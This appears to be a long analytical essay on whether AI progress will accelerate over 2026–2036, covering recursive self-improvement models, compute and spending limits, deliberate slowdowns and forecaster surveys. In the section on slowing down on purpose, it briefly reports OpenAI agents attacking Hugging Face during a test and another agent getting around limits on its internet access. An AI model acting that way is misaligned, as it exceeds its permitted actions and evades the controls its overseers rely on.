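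If research effort stays constant and β is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by adding researchers and chips. If effort grows at a constant rate, software's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate, because at that pace rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, research effort and software both triple every year, and AI then gives research effort a sudden, one-time doubling. Software's growth rate doubles immediately. But better software makes the next ideas harder to find, so the growth rate is only 20% above its original level after one year and 6% above it after two. Eventually the software is twice as good as it would have been, a lead of about seven and a half months. To keep software growing at the doubled rate, the company would need effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold.

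The jump that came with Anthropic's larger Mythos models may be another one-off gain. Toby Ord estimates that the rest of the company's speed-up is only about 1.4-fold, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers and covers AI risk.

### When better AI supplies the effort

Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run roughly twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the formula gives

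g = c·A^(λ−β)

and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table sets β at 1 and the first doubling at 12 months.

| λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 6.5 years | 30 years |

When λ is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI researchers keep multiplying. When λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinite efficiency after about 7.7 years. No program can be infinitely efficient, so the model must fail before then, but we can't use it to predict when. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a ceiling. Code that already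 runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

With λ at 0.7, each improvement would take longer to find than the last, so an "intelligence explosion" wouldn't follow. This is a counterexample to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an explosion would unquestionably follow.

People now call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but disagree about what counts. Some mean any use of AI to improve AI, some mean full automation of the research, and others mean feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. In the simple model, this can happen only if λ is greater than β.

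*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. AI research could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress rapidly while below 1. Anthropic's doubled pace therefore doesn't show whether the company is above 1.

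### How large are the returns?

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio can be calculated from steady growth. If software grows λ/β times as fast as effort, then dividing software's growth rate by effort's growth rate gives λ/β.

Computer chips show why the ratio matters more than β alone. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so ideas had clearly become harder to find. But density had doubled about 20 times in that period while research effort had doubled only about four times, a ratio of nearly five. Research can get much harder and still have returns high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, if the product could do the research.

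For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that both software efficiency and research effort have tripled each year, which puts the ratio at 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Neither growth rate is well known. They cite estimates that better pretraining alone cuts the computation needed for a given capability threefold a year, and that improvements across all stages of training cut it 3.5-fold or tenfold. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

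The ratio is 2.1 if software improves tenfold a year while effort triples, but 0.5 if software improves only threefold while effort grows tenfold. Effort may well have grown more than threefold a year recently, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The ratio also assumes steady growth, so it is less reliable if AI has already changed the growth rate.

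### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI doesn't yet supply all the research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues also need to know how much a better model adds. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the result is above 1:

(return to research) × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency)

The return to research is the ratio λ/β, which is set at 1. The last number comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computation used to train them. Multiplying computation by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points. The estimate assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more computation. The product is then above 1 if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

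Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues had no direct measurement of this gain, so they estimated it roughly from a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that figure is right, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point.

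That result depends heavily on the return to research. If software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and 9% is enough. The ECI is some evidence for the lower rate of improvement. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the same formula gives an annual ECI rise of 16 to 18 points if software improves threefold a year, and 24 or 25 points if it improves tenfold. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year, much less than the tenfold rate implies.

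The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition is about the gain from the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but may soon be. In a note for METR (2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

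### Experiments need computing power

An AI company can run thousands of copies of an AI that is good at research, but the copies need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10%. If the copies have to wait for the same chips, adding more of them may not speed up research much.

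How much extra labour speeds up research when computing power is fixed depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Let L be research labour and E be computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If research effort is √(L·E), a standard assumption in economics, then a thousand times as much labour raises effort about 32-fold if E stays fixed. If effort is instead 2/(1/L + 1/E), which makes labour half as good a substitute for computing power, effort never quite doubles, however much labour is added.

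In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which assumption is closer to the truth by comparing how companies responded when the relative prices of researchers and computing power changed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Because such different outcomes are still possible, any confident answer about an intelligence explosion depends mostly on which assumption is chosen.

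The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* shows how a large speedup in engineering can become a small speedup in overall progress, even without a hard limit. It starts from an estimate that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast at a leading company. But engineering is only part of researchers' work, and better algorithms depend on experiments as well as that work. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress, and the rest comes from more training computation and data. The post concludes that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. METR's later estimate for Anthropic implies a much larger effect, about 1.7-fold, but the two estimates may describe models of quite different ability.

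One reply to the objection is that AI may choose better experiments as well as propose more of them. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared research decisions by its models and by people, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Another reply is that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on each chip. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one through software.

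METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic. In the passages Zvi quotes, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress within 12 months. But it isn't confident, because its view changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis. According to 80,000 Hours, a researcher told METR that people found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This is more ambiguous than it sounds, because testing ten ideas takes more computing power than testing one.

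A related objection concerns the final training run, and it has better evidence behind it. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of pretraining by 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Some advances evidently pay off only at large scale. In an extreme version of this, capability C depends on software A and training computation T as

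C = min(A, T)·T

If T is 1,000, raising A from 100 to 1,000 makes C ten times as large, but raising A further doesn't increase C until the company trains with more computation. Past algorithmic progress happened while the computation used in training runs was growing several-fold a year, so it may be a poor guide to what AI systems doing research could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

### What the agents have done so far

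Most of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about AI in their own research measure activity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code.

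The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

The share of research that AI carries out from start to finish is closer to the measure the model requires. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research this way early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. It also reports that Anthropic, in its latest stock-market filing, says AI now speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold the company set itself. That claim is about the pace of progress, which a one-off boost could also double for a while.

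Tests outside the companies show smaller gains. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at the pay METR assumed, and that most of that time is spent on ideas that fail. METR gave six AI models the code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such improvements. The models made only small contributions.

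The contest may understate what AI can do, because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot is very useful while it clears the lower branches, but its early pace is a bad guide to how fast it will pick the rest. Many researchers have remarked that agents find only the easy improvements. Agents do better on fresh tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (Forecasting AI Futures) reports that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours.

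Choosing and pursuing an original question is harder to test, and rating a proposal evidently doesn't show whether the research will work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chenglei Si and others in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human researchers' ideas. But when Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra tried four times to have AI carry out research on its own, they found weaknesses in its judgement and execution.

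If AI improves only some parts of the research, the parts it can't improve soon limit further progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computation. If AI eliminated the computation for one, training would be twice as efficient, but all later gains would have to come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". It could look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, especially in work such as making code run faster, where a computer can quickly check whether an idea succeeded.

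The same unevenness could affect what AI can do outside AI research. An AI that is very good at optimising algorithms may keep getting better at that, and at mathematics and programming, while its other abilities grow at the old rate. The ECI could then accelerate while economic output didn't. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, although a narrow system might also discover a method that helps with everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

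### How well do people judge their own speed-up?

Cunningham and colleagues most lack a measure of how much research gains from a better model. Estimates of this come mainly from asking people, who can be wrong, as METR's best-known experiment showed. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

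Those tools are long out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents new data in which newer models appeared to make developers faster, but the experiment had become unreliable. People who rely on AI don't want to do tasks without it, so a trial that forbids AI on half the tasks tends to lose the people and tasks that benefit most, which understates the gain.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown. Technical workers surveyed by METR in May 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview and, by October, a twelvefold gain from an unreleased model. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the later figures by that factor would still leave large gains, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size. Someone who uses AI to run ten analyses may count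 all ten as output, even though without AI they would have run only the most promising one.

Processing survey answers also introduces errors. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in its small staff survey as a "no".

The October figure is double the one for Claude Mythos 5. At 15% a point, effort doubles in five ECI points, so if the figure were accurate and the newer model scored less than five points higher, Anthropic would be over the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to run a randomised trial of what extra capability adds. A company could give its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others. A 15% difference between models one point apart would be hard to detect, but a twofold difference between models five points apart should be obvious,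 provided the teams with the older model agreed to keep using it.

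## What could slow AI progress before 2036?

Spending on AI chips can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2026, however much AI helps with research. After the first quarter of that year, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion of planned capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 77% more than in 2025. The table shows the results of different growth rates. World output is a little over $120 trillion a year, and the last column assumes that it grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

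| Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2031 | Spending in 2036 | Share of world output in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $12.6 trillion | $219 trillion | 112% |
| 40% | $3.9 trillion | $21 trillion | 11% |
| 30% | $2.7 trillion | $10 trillion | 5% |

If spending by four companies kept growing 77% a year, it would rise from 0.6% of world output in 2026 to about 5% in 2030, and would exceed world output by 2036. This growth therefore has to slow within the decade, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

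Forecasters already expect growth in capital spending to slow. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the four companies' planned spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion after third-quarter results and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, an increase of about 37%. The research firm TrendForce, which counts nine companies, including Oracle and four from China, expects their spending to rise 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Its earlier forecast for 2027 was 50%, so the slowdown may be milder than analysts expect.

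The companies are also running out of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion left over in the past twelve months after running costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter. Further growth depends on new revenue or borrowing. The four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

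Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan and that its cloud business could grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Revenue growing at 40% a year can support spending that grows at the same rate, but it can't support 77% growth for long. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

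### From spending to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much METR's time horizon would slow if computation did. In their model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the same research formula that Cunningham and colleagues use, except that the only research effort is computing power for experiments. In the long run,

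growth of time horizon = γ·(growth of training computation + (λ/β)·growth of experimental computation)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training computation rises by 1%, and λ/β is the return to research. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. If algorithms did not change, ten times as much training computation would make the horizon 2.8 times as long.

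If training and experiments keep their shares of total computation, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the horizon. When the calculation also includes a growing number of human researchers, the horizon's growth rate still falls by about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one step of this argument on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training computation, flattening somewhat among the largest models. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

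OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025 imply that computation will grow normally until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If computation grows this way, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delays would be longer if the flattening among the largest models is real.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it starts. If the horizon doubles every 7 months until the start of 2028 and every 14 months after that, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 under the 7-month trend comes one year late, and one expected at the start of 2032 comes four years late.

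The dates that Whitfill and colleagues project already look too late. The horizon reached at least 16 hours in early 2026, about 3.4 doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At seven months each, those doublings would take two years, and OpenAI's projected slowdown would hardly have begun by then. METR's investigation of Anthropic is a bigger problem for the model, which can't easily explain a doubling of pace that didn't come from faster growth in training computation. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions rule out a self-sustaining acceleration driven by AI researchers.

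The model is more useful as a cautious case. Suppose spending grows by 30% a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. Computation would then grow 1.82-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's computation and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If that continues, the horizon will double every 14 months and grow about 400-fold in ten years, from 16 hours to more than three working years.

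That gain in hours would be about 400 times AI's total gain by 2026, but the growth factor would be far smaller than the 28,800-fold rise between 2019 and 2026.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow because each further gain takes much more computation than the one before. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. Companies have done this once, and he doubts they could do it more than one more time. If the same relation holds at every scale, ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the error.

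Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason avoided this problem for a while, but Ord thinks its returns are poor too. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much computation to match the benefit of letting a finished model use 100 times as much computation on each problem.

Such poor returns matter little while reinforcement learning uses a tiny share of training computation. If its share is 0.1%, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only about 10% to the total. Once its share reaches half, another hundredfold increase makes the total about 50 times as large. The easy gains end at that point, even if the method works as well as before.

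In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026, when a lot of new computing power was due to arrive. He also warned that METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies can lengthen them by spending more on each task. METR's chart alone is therefore a poor test of his prediction. A fairer test would compare what successive models can do for the same money.

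Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that the field has twice found a new approach when an old one ran into trouble. It argues that even without another new approach, algorithms get about three times as efficient each year and hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar. Together these would multiply effective computation by about 4.2 a year, even if AI investment stayed a constant share of the economy.

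Growth of 4.2-fold a year is about 1.7 million-fold over ten years. By Ord's own figures, that is enough to halve the remaining error once more, so the two sides disagree less about the scaling law than they seem to.

The disagreement is over whether algorithms would keep improving threefold a year if investment levelled off. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if spending stayed flat and experiments could grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, algorithms would improve about 1.4-fold a year, and effective computation would grow about 700-fold in a decade. That result holds only if computing power is the bottleneck in research.

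### Chips, electricity, data and running costs

Shortages of computing equipment were already delaying some projects in 2026. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital spending for the year. Companies that have to order so far ahead can't quickly increase supply when a new method makes more computation worthwhile.

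Chip supply will probably become a harder limit around 2030. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by then companies could carry out training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with chips and electricity the tightest constraints. If training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest would reach that size in about 2029. Going much further would require many more chip factories, which take years to build.

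If spending on chips levelled off, the number in use would keep growing for several years. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years. A company whose spending has grown by 77% a year bought most of its equipment recently, so all the equipment it has in use cost only about 2.2 times its latest annual spending. If spending then stayed flat, the company would buy more equipment than it retired until it had six years' worth. That would be about 2.7 times as much as when spending levelled off, even before counting improvements in the chips.

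Oracle's plans show how much electricity data centres could need. UDN reports that the company will add 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years and have more than 10 gigawatts by the end of its 2028 financial year. Ten gigawatts is about 2% of average American electricity use. If Oracle's capacity then doubled every year, by about the start of 2034 it would need as much electricity as the whole country uses now.

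Companies can delay the limit on electricity supply by building abroad, generating their own power and buying more efficient chips. Electricity is therefore more likely to slow growth gradually in the early 2030s than to stop it in a particular year, though waiting for grid connections can delay individual sites much sooner.

Training text may run short earlier. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun with no obvious halt in progress, as OpenAI's perplexity figures fell steeply in 2026. Companies can also train on text that models write, or on tasks with answers a computer can check.

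Reinforcement learning helps mainly with work that a computer can check. A shortage of human text might therefore slow progress in judgement or good writing while mathematics and programming kept improving. The slowdown would take time to appear in benchmarks.

Running costs already limit what people can do with the best models. Meta told investors that its Muse model takes a lot of computation to run, but that it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 of AI a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, an expense that few jobs would justify.

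If costs fell tenfold a year, the same use would cost $60,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. High running costs would then delay the spread of an ability by a year or two but would not limit it permanently. They would keep slowing progress if every further advance needed ten times as much computation per task, which is close to what Ord fears.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies could also choose to slow down. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September it paused training of its most capable models when another agent got around limits on its internet access. These pauses were short enough that OpenAI still had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

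Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

In the second essay, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

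Two estimates suggest that these measures would change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

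The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's median estimate is that postponing the pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities even less, by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their algorithms while they wait, so the run uses better methods when it starts.

The two estimates agree partly because both use a model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's own organisation. In that model, AI greatly speeds up AI research. If AI's actual contribution is smaller, keeping a new AI model out of research for two months will slow progress even less.

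Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has waited at all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since its stock-market filing in October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would be legally risky. But the 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

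Independent evaluators inside an AI company could check its records. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks AI companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Until evaluators get that access, forecasters can't use the length of an announced wait as a measure of lost research time.

A delay at one company may hardly slow the field. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. By the same reasoning, a rival can take the lead while Anthropic waits, so the best available model still improves almost on schedule. A US law would apply to all American companies, but Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind.

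Over ten years, a single delay of a few months makes little difference. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 17 times in a decade. A 126-day delay removes about 0.6 of a doubling and leaves the final horizon about a third shorter, a smaller change than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A wait that lengthened every generation of models would matter much more. If a generation took six months and the law added two months to each, companies would complete 15 generations in ten years instead of 20. This is close to the largest slowdown a 60-day rule could cause, because the calculation assumes that research stops during the wait.

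Lifland wants governments to aim for an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an international agreement to slow down for many years. A five-year halt would remove half of the decade's growth. At the end of 2026, no such agreement existed, and Amodei's milder speed limit had no published bill or sponsor in Congress.

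## What do forecasters expect now, and why do they disagree?

Published dates for when AI will match or replace human workers range from 2027 to 2116, largely because forecasters define the milestone differently. Hardly any of the forecasts directly address whether AI will improve more from 2026 to 2036 than it did in the decade before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of the institute's standing panel in spring 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's dates as of five days after METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

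| Forecasters | Milestone | Condition | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 2,778 AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could take over every occupation | The same | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
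| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus: about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | A general AI system that passes four tests, one of them physical | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project: six authors, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

### What the surveys measure

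Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the typical expert considers AGI unlikely by 2036 but far from impossible.

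Asking panellists what the panel will agree on has led to a reporting error before. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since revised the report. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability, but the panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

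The 69-year gap between the two dates in the AI Impacts survey is hard to defend, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The first date has also moved from 2060, where it stood in the survey a year earlier. The researchers answered before reasoning models existed, so their dates are weak evidence of what they would expect now.

Different definitions could explain part of the 15 to 18 years between the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates. Metaculus requires a system to pass four tests, which is easier than outperforming professionals in every desk job, the Institute's standard. This is true even though one of the tests is assembling a complicated model car, a physical task that the Institute's definition leaves out. The forecasters also differ, because those on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, and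 people who follow AI closely may be more likely to choose this one.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically up to 2030.

### The revisions after METR's assessment

All of these surveys predate METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in response. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029 and that Lifland's median was about 2030. Now all six authors think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65%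 chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The project took METR's estimates to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. The project then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and their median date was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report for themselves gave mid-2028.

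The result depends heavily on METR's central estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold. If AI still accounted for 80% of that increase, it would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold, the figure Lifland and colleagues tried for May, and much of the apparent surprise would disappear. If the pace had tripled, AI would be speeding up progress more than twofold. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

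The AI Futures Project's dates had already moved a long way in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for the milestone from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

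The best 80% time horizon that April was 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 10.4 more doublings, or until late 2029 if each took four months. A median forecast of mid-2028 therefore requires each doubling to take less time than the last. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people strongly disagree about this, and that there may be no time horizon that corresponds to full automation. They began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers.

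A forecast that has moved by years in both directions within twelve months could easily be wrong by years now, though forecasters should revise their dates as often as the evidence changes.

Other people close to the field also changed their forecasts. 80,000 Hours reports that Ryan Greenblatt thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely because of METR's assessment. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gives about a one-in-three chance that companies build it within one year. Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and that many of his peers should have revised their dates months earlier.

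These revisions aren't independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters most worried about AI as a small world. When several of them revise their forecasts after reading the same partly redacted report, an outsider gains little more than one new piece of evidence. The article also reports that most of these forecasters still think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

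### What the forecasts imply about the next decade

The institute's questions about METR's time horizon come closest to comparing growth rates. The median expert expected the horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which would bring the horizon to eight hours in September 2027. If it takes until the middle of 2030 instead, the doubling time after 2026 is nearly three years.

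The experts may have expected a severe slowdown from 2027, or they may not have compared their two answers. The two medians may also come from different people, which could explain part of the mismatch. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, to a doubling about every 15 months. The panel's forecast for December already looks too low. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes in May, which is close to that forecast, though somewhat below Naam's estimate.

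If the horizon reached eight hours in 2030, it would already have gained more after 2026 than before it. If it then kept doubling only every three years, it would grow by a far smaller factor than in the last decade, and at a far lower rate. The experts' answers therefore fit a "yes" if "exceed" means a larger gain, and a "no" if it means a larger growth factor or a higher growth rate, provided that the slowdown they imply lasts until 2036.

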